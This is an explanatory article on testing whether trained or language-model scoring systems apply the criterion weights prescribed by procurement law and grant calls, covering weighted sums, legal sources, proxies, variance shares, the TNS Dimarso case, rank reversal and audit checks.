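# Testing whether a scoring model applies the criterion weights the law prescribes

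## Where scoring weights come from and how models came to apply them

Public bodies award contracts, grants and university places by scoring competing applications. When several qualities matter, such as technical quality and price, the body scores every application on each one. These qualities are called criteria, and each has a weight that sets how much it counts towards the total. The body often cannot choose the weights as it scores. A statute or regulation may fix a weight or set a minimum for it, and a buyer or funder that has published weights in its call must use them. A weight that is binding in this way is a prescribed weight (statisticians call it the nominal weight).

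For a long time, people scored each criterion and a spreadsheet calculated the weighted total. Trained models now do part of this work, and a model can produce plausible scores that reflect different weights from those prescribed, or something no criterion covers, such as how well the applicant writes. Giving a model the prescribed weights doesn't guarantee that it applies them, so someone has to test whether it does.

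### The weighted sum

The usual scoring formula is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here k is the number of criteria, x₁ is the application's sub-score on the first criterion (its mark on that criterion alone), w₁ is the weight of that criterion as a fraction, and so on up to k. The weights add up to 1. Take a tender that weights quality at 50, price at 30 and sustainability at 20, with every sub-score running from 0 to 100, and two bids for it:

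| Criterion | Weight | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.50 | 80 | 60 |
| Price | 0.30 | 60 | 95 |
| Sustainability | 0.20 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 1.00 | 72.0 | 72.5 |

For Bid A the sum is 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 40 + 18 + 14 = 72. Bid B gets 30 + 28.5 + 14 = 72.5 and wins by half a point.

Now suppose the scorer actually counts quality at 55 and price at 25. Bid A rises to 73, Bid B falls to 70.75, and the contract goes to Bid A's firm instead. Neither score would look odd to anyone reading the award notice.

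In effect the weights set exchange rates between criteria. With price at 0.3 and quality at 0.5, ten extra points on price make up for six lost points on quality. (Price itself needs converting into points first. One common method gives the cheapest bid 100 and every other bid 100 times the lowest price divided by its own, so a bid that costs a quarter more than the cheapest gets 80.)

### How a weight becomes binding

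In the European Union, the main rule is Article 67(5) of Directive 2014/24 on public contracts. The United Kingdom, then a member state, carried it over into *The Public Contracts Regulations 2015*. Under the Regulations, the buyer must state the relative weighting of each criterion in the procurement documents, unless it will decide on price alone. It may give a range instead of a single figure, with a sensible maximum spread. It may list the criteria in decreasing order of importance instead only if weighting is impossible "for objective reasons". The EU's Court of Justice added in its 2016 *TNS Dimarso* judgment that a buyer's evaluation method may not alter the published weights.

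The UK has since replaced those regulations with the Procurement Act 2023, and section 23 of the Act is looser. A buyer that uses more than one criterion must indicate their relative importance, but may do so by percentages, by a ranking or by "describing it in another way", and no longer has to justify not using percentages. The buyer must also describe how it will assess tenders against the criteria.

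United States federal law requires a solicitation, the document in which an agency invites proposals, to state the relative importance of the evaluation factors, but it has never required numerical weights. The solicitation must also state whether the factors other than price, taken together, are significantly more important than price, roughly equal to it or significantly less important. These requirements appear in both statute and the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, which regulators have recently overhauled.

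The more precisely a buyer states its weights, the more there is to test. If the tender above had published only the ranking "quality, then price, then sustainability", weights of 80, 15 and 5 would fit it as well as 50, 30 and 20. Bid A wins under the first set and Bid B under the second, and in neither case could the loser show that the weights broke a rule.

Grant funders publish weights too. Recent calls for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, which pay for researchers to work abroad, gave 50% of the weight to the excellence of the project, 30% to its impact and 20% to the quality of its implementation.

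### The Public Procurement Act proposed in 2026

EU rules may soon leave less room for awarding contracts without judging quality. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission adopted a proposal for a Public Procurement Act, a single regulation that would replace three directives and apply directly in every member state. According to that day's press release, *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic Public Procurement rules*, buyers would as standard award contracts on the best price-quality ratio. Quality criteria would account for at least 30% of the score, or 50% for labour-intensive contracts. Under this "comply or explain" rule, a buyer could depart from the standard by explaining how it will secure quality some other way. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* confirms that awards on price alone would remain lawful where the specifications or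 the contract's performance conditions already secure enough quality.

That would be a real change in practice. *Public procurement to focus on long-term value, instead of short-term price tag* (2026), by the campaign group ECOS, puts the share of public contracts that have gone to the cheapest offer at more than 60%. *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, was based on a draft and expected the main impact to fall on smaller purchases, with little effect on large ones, where buyers usually score quality already.

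The 30% floor applies to all the quality criteria together, and the buyer decides how much weight each one gets. Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *NGOs, trade unions, social economy organisations and progressive businesses welcome progress* (2026) complains that the same share has to cover staff qualifications, environmental and social aims, innovation and a preference for European suppliers, so more weight for one means less for the rest. The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference* points out that a supplier could earn some of the quality points for being European. In the example tender, sustainability would count as a quality criterion, which brings quality to 70% and clears both floors. The buyer could drop sustainability, move its 20 points to price, and still comply. An auditor therefore has to take the prescribed weight for sustainability from the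 published call.

A pre-adoption draft, which opens with the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, at least requires the buyer to publish that figure. Its article on award criteria requires buyers to specify the criteria and their relative weighting and, unlike the directive, doesn't provide for ranges or rankings. If that wording survives, auditors will more often have a definite number to test against. The draft sets the floor as a share of "total points awarded", which presumably means the points available, since the points earned differ between bids.

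None of this is law yet. Loyens & Loeff, another law firm, notes that the proposal has entered the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and Council must both agree, and that the regulation would apply two years after it enters into force. The price-quality rule also ran into difficulty within the Commission, where the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which vets impact assessments, gave a negative opinion in April 2026. In June the Board gave a positive opinion "with reservations" and asked for more detail on "comply or explain". Clifford Chance thought a revision of these provisions entirely plausible.

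The Commission's explanations contain little about automated evaluation. Its questions and answers describe automated checks of whether a company is eligible to bid, and Arachne+, a data-mining tool that scores procurements for the risk of fraud and conflicts of interest, but neither gives points to a tender.

The proposal may still push buyers towards models that score bids. Ranking bids by price takes only a spreadsheet, but ranking them on quality takes people to read every bid, and small buyers have few staff to do this. The European Commission estimated in the draft that the price-quality rules would cost bidders €233 million a year and public authorities €92 million. A cheap tool for reading bids will appeal to towns that have to pay part of that €92 million.

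### Two kinds of scoring model

A scoring model is a trained system that scores or ranks applications. Some learn from past decisions. A developer collects old applications with the scores or awards that panels gave them, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions are close to the panels' results. No one enters the prescribed weights, such as 50, 30 and 20. The model learns whatever the panels did in practice, so if the last five tenders weighted price at 60, a model trained on them will probably give price too much weight in a tender that weights it at 30.

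Correlated criteria make this worse. Suppose that in the old tenders each bid's sustainability sub-score equalled its quality sub-score. Weights of 50, 30 and 20 then give exactly the same totals on the old data as weights of 70, 30 and 0, so that data gives no evidence for the lawful set over the other. The totals differ only for a bid whose quality and sustainability sub-scores differ, such as a high-quality bid with poor sustainability.

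Other buyers use a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text, and give it the application along with a rublic of written scoring instructions. The rubric may well state the weights explicitly. But the model processes "quality counts for 50%" through the same learned computations as the applicant's own prose, and none of those computations has to multiply a quality sub-score by 0.5. Current models can calculate the weighted sum correctly if someone asks them to write it out. If a model returns only "74", a reader can't tell from the number whether it did the calculation.

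That last arrangement is called holistic scoring. The buyer tells the model the weights and gets back one overall score or a ranking. In separate scoring, the model gives a sub-score for each criterion, and the weights are applied outside the model by ordinary arithmetic. This guarantees that the weights are multiplied correctly, which is valuable, but it can't guarantee that the sub-scores are sound. For example, the model might mark quality more generously when the price is attractive, so that each extra point on price also raises the quality sub-score by 0.2. If price has a weight of 0.3 and quality 0.5, each point on price then moves the total by 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. An auditor who calculated the weight of price from changes in the total would get 40, not the 30 in the spreadsheet. This is called the recovered weight, and it is the weight the bidders actually faced.

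### Proxies

Sometimes a feature that is not a criterion influences the score in place of a criterion it correlates with. This feature is a proxy.

For example, the firm that already holds a contract knows the buyer's systems, so its plan is often better than its rivals'. Suppose that panels have given incumbents high marks for quality over the years. A model trained on those marks can reproduce most of them by detecting signs that the bidder is the incumbent, such as a reference to the current contract or the buyer's in-house jargon. The plan's quality then has little effect on the score. If an incumbent and a newcomer submit equally good bids, each worth 70 on quality, 80 on price and 60 on sustainability, the formula gives both 35 + 24 + 12 = 71. If the model adds five points for the signs of incumbency, the newcomer needs ten more points on quality to match the incumbent's score.

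Comparing the model's scores with the panels' would not reveal this, because on average incumbents did write better plans. The errors affect strong newcomers and complacent incumbents, and the old data may contain few of either.

Whether a feature is a proxy depends on the call for tenders. *The Public Contracts Regulations 2015* list the experience of the staff who will do the work among the things a buyer may score, so a buyer that publishes this as a criterion may reward it. Loyens & Loeff report that under the 2026 proposal, buyers could no longer require prior public-sector experience as a condition of bidding unless the contract's complexity justifies it. A model that favours incumbents would reintroduce a version of that barrier through its scores, without anyone having decided to do so.

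### Where buyers and funders use them in 2026

Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* describes a solicitation (notice H9240026RE001) in which US Special Operations Command disclosed that it may use AI to help review proposals. The tasks include summarising proposals, checking them against the solicitation's requirements and "highlighting areas of potential strength, weakness, or risk". Government staff make all final judgements, and the command rules out delegating any decision to the tool.

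Formally, then, no model scores anything. The law firm isn't reassured, and it has a point. Many US agencies award contracts by a "best-value tradeoff", in which they may pay more for a better proposal, and the award then rests essentially on the listed strengths, weaknesses and risks. If the tool flags every technical weakness but misses half of the weaknesses on sustainability, sustainability loses part of its weight before a human evaluator opens the file.

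The command also describes the tool as "an output-only system" and does not save the reports it generates. A later auditor could not read the reports the evaluators received, and would have to run the tool again on the same proposals, if the same version still exists.

Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported on 27 October that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids. Agencies must state the relative importance of the factors whether or not they use a model, but they have no prescribed way to show that a model's scores reflect that importance.

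Grant funders face similar pressures. Almeida (2026), in *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding*, written for the consultancy Technopolis, describes growing numbers of applications, scarce evaluators and authorities that want faster decisions. Almeida separates AI that informs a decision from AI that determines one, and sees clear value in using AI to check formal eligibility, such as deadlines, mandatory forms and tax compliance. Those checks are mostly yes-or-no and carry no weights. Weights apply to the judgement of merit, where Almeida's distinction is also hardest to maintain, because a panel with forty files to read in a week may decide many of them on the basis of an AI summary that was only meant to inform it.

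Applicants who suspect that a model was used to score them have so far had little evidence. In the bid protest *Salient CRGT*, decided in January 2026, a losing company alleged that the agency had improperly relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. The company later abandoned the argument, seemingly because it lacked supporting information, Burr & Forman write. They advise contractors to ask pointed questions about AI in the debriefing that follows a lost bid.

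## Turn the prescribed weight into a claim that can be tested

A buyer who writes "quality counts for 50%" in a call for tenders seldom adds what it is 50% of. An auditor has to settle this before testing anything, because the same scores can honour the weight under one reading and miss it badly under another. Three readings are common:

- As a coefficient, it means that one more point on quality adds half a point to the total. With price at 30%, a point of quality is then worth 1.67 points of price.
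- As a variance share, it means that differences in quality account for half of the variation in the final scores.
- As a share of influence on who wins, it means that quality settles the result about as often as everything else put together.

Specialists also use "weight" ambiguously. Kovacic's *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for people who build indices, lists both relative importance and trade-offs as the meaning of a weight.

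### A coefficient needs a scale

A coefficient can be interpreted only if the scale of the sub-score it multiplies is fixed. Suppose the evaluators in the example tender mark quality out of 10 and price out of 100, and nobody converts the marks to a common scale. The spreadsheet still multiplies quality by the published weight of 0.5, but a perfect plan now earns 5 points instead of 50, while the cheapest bid still earns 30 for price.

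Decision analysts avoid this problem by using swing weights. A swing weight is the value of moving a bid from the bottom of a criterion's scale to the top, which in the example tender is 50 points for quality, 30 for price and 20 for sustainability. The buyer has to define the bottom and the top. If 100 on quality means "meets every requirement", most serious bidders will score close to 100 and quality will hardly separate them. If it means the best plan the buyer can imagine, the same bidders might score anywhere between 40 and 75. A weight of 50 therefore represents a different improvement in quality on each scale, even though both run from 0 to 100.

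Normalisation, the conversion of raw figures to a common scale, can also change the exchange rate while the weights stay the same. A popular method scores the worst bid 0 and the best 100, and places the others between them in proportion to their values. If prices run from €900,000 to €1,000,000, the 30 points for price cover a range of €100,000, so a bidder loses 3 points for each extra €10,000. If another firm then bids €1.4 million, the 30 points cover €500,000, and a bidder loses 0.6 points for the same €10,000.

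Telgen and Schotanus, in *Supplier selection requires full transparency*, show how much freedom this gives a buyer. Their example tender gives 40% to price and 60% to quality, which they measure by delivery time. Supplier 1 offers €4,200 and 18 weeks, Supplier 2 offers €4,500 and 15 weeks, and Supplier 3 offers €4,750 and 13 weeks. Quality earns 60 points minus the number of weeks. They then try four ways of turning price into points out of 40, which produce these totals:

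| Points for price | Supplier 1 | Supplier 2 | Supplier 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 − 0.002 × price | 73.6 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 3 |
| 40 × √((5,000 − price) ÷ 5,000) | 58.0 | 57.6 | 55.9 | 1 |
| 75 − 35 × price ÷ lowest price | 82.0 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 2 |
| 40 × lowest price ÷ price | 82.0 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 3 |

Every supplier wins at least once, though the published weights stay at 40 and 60 throughout. Telgen and Schotanus also prove that a buyer who chooses the scale after seeing the bids can make any supplier win, provided that no mixture of the other bids beats that supplier on every criterion.

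They also state as a theorem that the weights play no role in the comparison, which is too strong because the weights do constrain the buyer once the slope of the price scale is public. A price in euros is multiplied by the weight times that slope, so a buyer who is free to choose the slope can cancel out any weight. For an auditor, "price has a weight of 0.3" is therefore a complete claim only when the price formula is stated with it.

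### The variance share depends on the bids

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of scores from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Suppose that in the example tender the sub-scores on the three criteria are independent, meaning that a bid's sub-score on one gives no information about its sub-scores on the others. The evaluators thought all the plans were decent and marked quality within a narrow band, while the prices differed a great deal. Each criterion then contributes its weight times its standard deviation, squared, to the variance of the total:

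| Criterion | Weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation | Squared | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 9% |
| Price | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 36 | 82% |
| Sustainability | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 9% |

The spreadsheet applied the formula correctly, but an auditor who expected to find 50, 30 and 20 here would suspect that somebody had rigged the tender to favour cheap bids.

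The variance shares wouldn't match the weights even if all three criteria had the same standard deviation. They would be about 66%, 24% and 11%, because squaring exaggerates the differences between the weights. The shares also change from one tender to the next. If next year's bidders all charge similar prices, so that the standard deviation for price falls from 20 to 4, price's variance share drops from 82% to 15% under the same formula.

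*Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) makes a related criticism of principal component analysis, a statistical technique that some index builders use to derive weights from data. The weights it produces reflect how much the indicators vary rather than how much they matter, which is what the builder wanted to know.

In real tenders the criteria are rarely independent, since a well-run firm tends to write a good plan and to have a decent environmental record too. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, proposed a measure of importance that still works in that case. It is the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson described in 1905:

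Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) ÷ V(y)

Here y is the final score, xᵢ is the sub-score on criterion i, V is the variance, and E(y | xᵢ) is the average final score among applications with a given sub-score. To estimate it, an analyst plots the final scores against the sub-score, fits a smooth curve through the points, and divides the variance of the curve's heights by the variance of the final scores. The result is the fraction of the variation that would disappear, on average, if one could hold that sub-score fixed. (Analysts who study how a model responds to its inputs use the same ratio.)

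When the criteria are independent, their correlation ratios are the 9%, 82% and 9% above. When criteria correlate, each ratio includes variation that the criterion shares with the others, so the ratios can add up to more than 1. Another measure, the effective weight, is the covariance between a criterion's weighted sub-score and the total, divided by the variance of the total. Effective weights always add up to 1, but some can be negative, which makes them hard to interpret as shares.

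Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration. She adjusts the three measures to have equal spreads and gives each a third of the weight. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and publications correlate with neither. The correlation ratio is then 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the others. The dean could fairly say that she weighted the measures equally, but a researcher could also fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publishing.

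They then tested six published indices. For each index, they scaled the weights and the correlation ratios so that the most heavily weighted criterion had a value of 1 on both, and recorded the largest gap between any criterion's weight and its ratio. A gap of 0 would mean a perfect match.

| Index | Largest gap | Where it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index 2010 | 0.07 | Three equally weighted parts, with ratios from 0.84 to 0.90 |
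| Index of African Governance | 0.34 | Five equal weights, but the rule of law dominates |
| Shanghai university ranking 2008 | 0.36 | Weights of 10% and 20% have nearly equal effects |
| Times Higher Education ranking 2008 | 0.42 | Employers' opinions have 10% of the weight and 24% of the summed importance |
| Human Development Index 2009 | 0.63 | Weights from 11% to 33%, with ratios from 0.78 to 0.84 |
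| Sustainable Society Index | 0.91 | Two equally weighted parts, one with a ratio near two-thirds and the other below a tenth |

In the 2009 Human Development Index, life expectancy, literacy, school enrolment and income are so closely correlated that ranking countries by any one of them gives roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic".

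### Importance that no lawful weights can deliver

Closing such a gap by adjusting the weights can require negative weights. Paruolo and colleagues showed that when final scores rise in a straight line with each sub-score, exactly one set of weights that adds up to 1 delivers a given set of target importances. It is proportional to Σ⁻¹g, where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the sub-scores, and g lists each criterion's standard deviation multiplied by the square root of its target. They applied the formula to five of the six indices, leaving out the 2010 Human Development Index because it multiplies its parts, and four of the five needed at least one negative weight.

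For example, if two criteria have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.9, the second has a correlation ratio 0.81 times that of the first even when its weight is zero, because it is still related to the score through the first. To make the second criterion half as important as the first, the designer would have to give it a negative weight of about −1.13 and give the first a weight of about 2.13.

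Later work improved the tools but met the same problem. In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) split each correlation ratio into a part that comes from the criterion itself and a part that comes from its correlation with the others. They also used a computer search to find the weights that bring the importances closest to their targets. For the Resource Governance Index, which covers 58 countries and gives one of its four components double weight, weights of 0.12, 1.30, −0.46 and 0.05 matched the targets exactly. When the weights had to be positive, the search put nearly all the weight on the double-weighted component and still missed the targets. For the Water Retention Index, whose five indicators correlate only weakly, moderate changes, such as cutting the weight on slope from 0.20 to 0.10, were enough to make all five equally important.

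*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) gives a direct formula for scores in which the variance each criterion shares with the total matches its intended relative importance. In simulated data, this match held however unevenly the criteria were correlated. But the algebra is essentially the same as that of Paruolo and colleagues, so the formula can also return negative weights. Beauducel and Kock suggest using it for investment funds, where a negative weight is at least conceivable.

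A negative weight on sustainability would be unacceptable in a public tender because it would take points away from greener bids. If an auditor required each criterion's share of the variance to equal its prescribed weight, a scorer that applied the published weights exactly could fail, and the buyer could pass only by violating its own call for tenders.

Variance shares are still worth computing. A share of 9% for quality gives an auditor good reason to ask why the quality marks differ so little. The plans may have been similar in quality, or the person or model marking them may not have assessed them carefully.

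### Who wins

A weight could be defined by its effect on the result, which is what applicants mostly care about. One measure of that effect is how often the bid with the better sub-score on a given criterion wins in a random pair of bids. If the sub-scores have bell-shaped distributions with the standard deviations above, the figure is about 86% for price and about 60% each for quality and sustainability. It would be 50% for a criterion that made no difference.

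Like variance shares, these figures depend on the bids. Bid A and Bid B both scored 70 on sustainability, so that criterion had no influence on the result of their tender, whatever its weight.

They also depend on the price formula. In *A comparative study of formulas for choosing the economically most advantageous tender*, Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij (2017) collected 38 formulas that combine price and quality and ran 27 of them on 382 real tenders. Pairs of formulas picked the same winner in 62% to 100% of the tenders, depending on the pair.

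For four of those tenders, they calculated a tipping point, the price weight above which the cheaper bid wins. In one, the cheaper bid was 1.97 with a quality score of 29%, and its rival was 2.05 with a score of 75%. Most people would pay 4% more for over twice the quality. If the buyer scores price by dividing the lowest price by each bid's price, the cheaper bid wins only when price has a weight above 92.3%. If the buyer instead gives full marks to the cheapest bid and none to the most expensive, the tipping point falls to 31.9%. A buyer who had published "price 50%, quality 50%" could therefore have awarded the contract to either firm, depending on which price formula it used, and bidders often never see that formula.

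### *TNS Dimarso*

The leading European case on this problem began with a housing survey. In January 2012 the Flemish Region invited bids for a survey of homes and their occupants in Flanders, with an estimated value of €1.4 million. As the Court of Justice's *TNS Dimarso* (2016) sets out, the call gave quality 50 out of 100 and price 50 out of 100. Four firms bid. The evaluation committee marked the quality of each bid as high, satisfactory or low, a scale that the call hadn't mentioned. It then looked at the prices and drew up a ranking:

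| Rank | Bidder | Quality | Price for 7,000 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ipsos Belgium | High | €913,570 |
| 2 | Significant GfK | High | €975,520 |
| 3 | TNS Dimarso | High | €987,360 |
| 4 | New Information & Data | Low | €842,608 |

Dimarso asked Belgium's Council of State to annul the award. According to the Court of Justice's *Opinion of Advocate General*, the firm argued that each bid should have received between 0 and 50 points for quality. More fundamentally, it complained that such a vague scale gave price more than its announced 50% weight, according to a passage from the same opinion that Sanchez-Graells quotes in *Should evaluation committees Be Banned From Using 'soft quality metrics'*. The law firm Bevan Brittan likewise says in *Disclosure of evaluation methodology in public procurements* that price alone separated the three bids marked "high".

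That is true, but quality did eliminate the cheapest bid. If the committee had instead given 50 points for "high" quality, 0 for "low", and 50 times the lowest price divided by the bidder's own for price, Ipsos would have scored 96.1, Significant 93.2, Dimarso 92.7 and New Information & Data 50, which is the same ranking. So nobody could show from the ranking alone that the committee had departed from 50/50.

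On those figures, Dimarso trailed Ipsos by about 3.4 points on price. If its plan deserved 48 out of 50 and Ipsos's deserved 44, Dimarso should have come out ahead. But both plans were graded "high", and the three-grade scale could not record differences within a grade, so the better plan would have earned no extra points.

The Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether a buyer must publish its evaluation method in advance, and the Court held that it need not. A committee must have some leeway, though in principle it should settle its method before it opens the bids. But the method may not alter the award criteria or their relative weighting. The Court said that the Flemish procedure apparently couldn't reflect differences in quality relative to price in line with the 50/50 weighting, and that it could give price "decisive weight". It left the final check to the Belgian judges.

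The ruling fits the coefficient reading best. The Court requires the weighting to be clear from the start of the procedure and forbids changing it during the procedure. A buyer can promise in advance that a point of quality will be worth a point of price, but it can't promise a variance share or a degree of influence on who wins, because both depend on which bids arrive and shift whenever one drops out. The fault the Court identified also concerned the exchange rate between criteria, since the procedure didn't let better quality offset a higher price.

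The Court can't have meant to ban one criterion from settling the outcome. If it had, any tender in which the bidders happened to offer equally good plans would be unlawful, because price would decide it. Some of the Court's language does lend support to such a ban. It wrote that published weights should let bidders establish the "actual importance" of one criterion relative to another, and a losing bidder could read "decisive weight" as prohibiting any single criterion from deciding the result.

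The Court seemed to consider three grades too few for a contract with 50% of the weight on quality, but it didn't settle whether five would be enough. It also didn't address a scale that is fine on paper but that the marker barely uses. A language model that gives every plan between 74 and 78 out of 100 has in practice about as many grades as the Flemish committee, even if a spreadsheet then multiplies its marks by exactly 0.5. An auditor should therefore check the coefficient on the sub-scores and, separately, whether the sub-scores reflect real differences between applications.

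### Price scores that depend on rival bids

Many buyers score price relative to the other bids, most often by dividing the lowest price by each bidder's price. How many euros a quality point is worth then depends on who else bids.

Suppose two firms compete under the example weights and tie on sustainability. The first bids €1 million and scores 70 on quality. The second bids €1.25 million and scores 81. Their price sub-scores are 100 and 80, which puts the first firm 6 points ahead on price. The second makes up 5.5 points on quality, so the first wins by half a point. Now a third firm submits a very poor plan at €800,000. It has no chance of winning, but its price is now the lowest, so the other two firms' price sub-scores fall to 80 and 64. The first firm's lead on price shrinks to 4.8 points, and the second firm wins.

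This is called rank reversal. Ho Chen (2008), in *An economic approach to public procurement*, blamed relative scores for serious shortcomings in the award systems that buyers use. Buyers tend to answer that rank reversal hardly ever happens. Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues (2022), in *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders*, checked this on 303 Dutch tenders. Adding fictional losing bids changed the winner in about one in five tenders without a minimum quality threshold, while removing real losing bids changed it in about one in 40 under a curved relative formula.

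The one-in-five figure measures how exposed these tenders are to such bids, few of which are submitted in practice. But Telgen and Schotanus point out that a supplier who knows the formula could ask a friendly firm to submit a very low bid of dismal quality. Portugal prohibits relative scoring in public procurement, while South Africa requires it for price whenever a public buyer uses several criteria.

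In *Proximus v Council* (2019), a dispute over a cybersecurity contract, the EU's General Court tolerated a price formula that bidders could exploit. The technical evaluation counted for 60% and price for 40%. Bevan Brittan's *Procurement when bidding the lowest is not enough* explains that the Council of the European Union scored each price against the sum of all the bids for the same package of services. Proximus, one of the bidders, showed that a firm could move costs from one package to another and get a high price score despite a higher overall price. According to *MEAT methodology examined in recent case*, a summary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, the court found that Proximus had failed to show that the formula was incapable of identifying the best tender.

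An auditor will therefore encounter relative formulas and has to test against them as written. The coefficient on the price sub-score is 0.3 in every tender, but the effect of a one-euro difference on the score varies, so the auditor must recalculate the price sub-scores for each tender before pooling any data. A model that scores bids holistically, reading one at a time, cannot follow a published method that uses a relative formula, because its input doesn't include the lowest price for comparison.

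### When the call gives only an order

Some calls rank the criteria and give no numbers. The claim then becomes a set of inequalities. For "quality, then price, then sustainability" it is

w₁ > w₂ > w₃ ≥ 0, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1.

Under this order, quality must have more than a third of the weight, price less than half and sustainability less than a third. If a model's recovered weights are 38% for quality, 42% for price and 20% for sustainability, it has broken the order, subject to the margin of error, because price outweighs quality.

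The auditor can also test the order of the criteria on pairs of bids without estimating any weights. The auditor subtracts the second bid's sub-scores from the first's, starting with the most important criterion, and keeps a running total of the differences. If the total starts above zero and never falls below it, the first bid must win under every set of weights that respects the order. For example, if the first bid scores 80, 60 and 70 and the second scores 70, 65 and 70, the differences are 10, −5 and 0, and the running totals are 10, 5 and 5. A model that prefers the second bid has therefore violated the order. For Bid A and Bid B, the differences are 20, −35 and 0, and the running totals are 20, −15 and −15. Either bid could win under weights that respect the order, so this pair can't be used as a test.

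A published range works the same way. "Quality between 45% and 55%" becomes 0.45 ≤ w₁ ≤ 0.55. An American solicitation stating that the non-price factors together are significantly more important than price implies that they have more than half of the weight, but leaves open how much more. The law can also prescribe weights when the buyer states none. The Belgian decree in force at the time of the Dimarso tender, as quoted by the Court of Justice, gave equal weight to criteria that the buyer hadn't listed in order of importance, so three such criteria would each have a prescribed weight of one third.

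### Writing the claim down

The auditor can now replace "quality counts for 50%" with something that a set of scores could contradict. It has three parts, filled in here for the example tender:

| Part | Entry for the example tender |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Coefficients. With the other sub-scores fixed, one more point raises the total by 0.5 on quality, 0.3 on price and 0.2 on sustainability. |
| Scale | All sub-scores run from 0 to 100. For quality and sustainability, the published descriptions define 0, 50 and 100. Price is 100 × lowest valid price ÷ own price. |
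| Population | All valid bids for this buyer's cleaning contracts from 2024 to 2026, including those from firms that had never worked for it. |

People are most likely to leave out the entry for population. A variance share depends on the population, as the fall from 82% to 15% showed. A coefficient should in principle be the same for every bid, but a trained model may apply 0.5 to ordinary plans and closer to 0.2 to excellent ones, or treat newcomers differently from incumbents. An average over bids that are mostly ordinary and mostly from incumbents would hide both differences. An auditor who has to name the population must find or write enough unusual bids to detect them.

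Before looking at the model's scores, the auditor should write all of this down, along with the tolerance, which is the largest gap that will still count as compliance. Otherwise it is too easy to choose whichever of the three meanings the scores happen to fit.

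## How auditors and courts check rule-based scoring

Auditors were checking scored tenders long before anyone gave the scoring to a model. Details differ between offices, but their routine usually comes to five checks:

1. Obtain the published criteria and weights, in the version that applied when bidding closed.
2. Recalculate every total from the sub-scores.
3. Trace a sample of the sub-scores to evidence in the bids.
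4. Look for criteria that the evaluators used but the buyer never published.
5. Check that nobody changed the rules after the buyer opened the bids.

Getting the right version of the call matters because buyers often amend it while it is open, and an evaluator can score against outdated weights.

Recalculation catches broken formulas, typing errors and wrong weights. Suppose a third firm joins the example tender with Bid C, which has sub-scores of 75 on quality, 70 on price and 60 on sustainability. The buyer's spreadsheet gives Bid C a total of 73.0, ahead of Bid A's 72.0 and Bid B's 72.5. The auditor recalculates the total as 37.5 + 21 + 12 = 70.5, which puts Bid C last. The spreadsheet formula had used Bid A's quality sub-score of 80 instead of Bid C's 75. Recalculation takes little enough work to do for every bid, but it doesn't check whether the sub-scores themselves are right.

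Tracing tests the sub-scores themselves. The auditor picks a mark, reads the evaluator's reason for it and looks for the passage in the bid that supports it. It also helps to work in the other direction, from a strong passage in the bid to the mark, because an evaluator who overlooked the passage will have left no comment on it. If a fraction p of the marks has no support, a random sample of n marks includes at least one unsupported mark with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5%, that is 64% with 20 marks and 95% with 59. A tender with twelve bids and three criteria has only 36 marks, so the auditor may as well check them all.

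To find unstated criteria, the auditor reads the evaluators' comments alongside the call and checks whether each complaint or compliment falls under a published criterion. To find late changes, the auditor compares the dates of the scoring guide and the price formula with the date the buyer opened the bids. Under *TNS Dimarso*, the committee should in principle have settled its method by then.

### What US bid protests test

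In the United States, a losing bidder can complain to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office that works for Congress. GAO's lawyers do much of this checking themselves and publish their findings.

In GAO's *Veterans Management Services, Inc* (2026), the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) wanted to hire support staff for its purchasing office and received 43 quotations. It had announced that past performance would be "approximately equal" to price in importance, and that experience from the past three years "may be viewed more favorably" than older experience. The contracting officer downloaded each firm's ratings from a government database, but removed every contract more than three years old before calculating what percentage of the ratings were "Exceptional", "Very Good" and so on. This excluded four of Veterans Management Services' contracts and six of the winner's.

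Anyone who recalculated the officer's percentages would probably have found them correct. GAO sustained the protest because the VA had told bidders that older work would count for less, then gave it no weight. Past performance was as important as price, so proper credit for the older contracts might have justified paying the protester's price of $2,997,106 instead of the winner's $2,432,378. The error was easy to prove because the officer had written in the award decision that she evaluated only the newer contracts.

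The VA had also treated contracts above $1 million as relevant and those below $100,000 as not relevant, without telling bidders about either threshold. GAO dismissed this complaint as too late because the solicitation was so obviously vague about relevance that the firm should have objected before bidding closed. An auditor has no such deadline and should record the thresholds as an unstated criterion, regardless of the protest's outcome.

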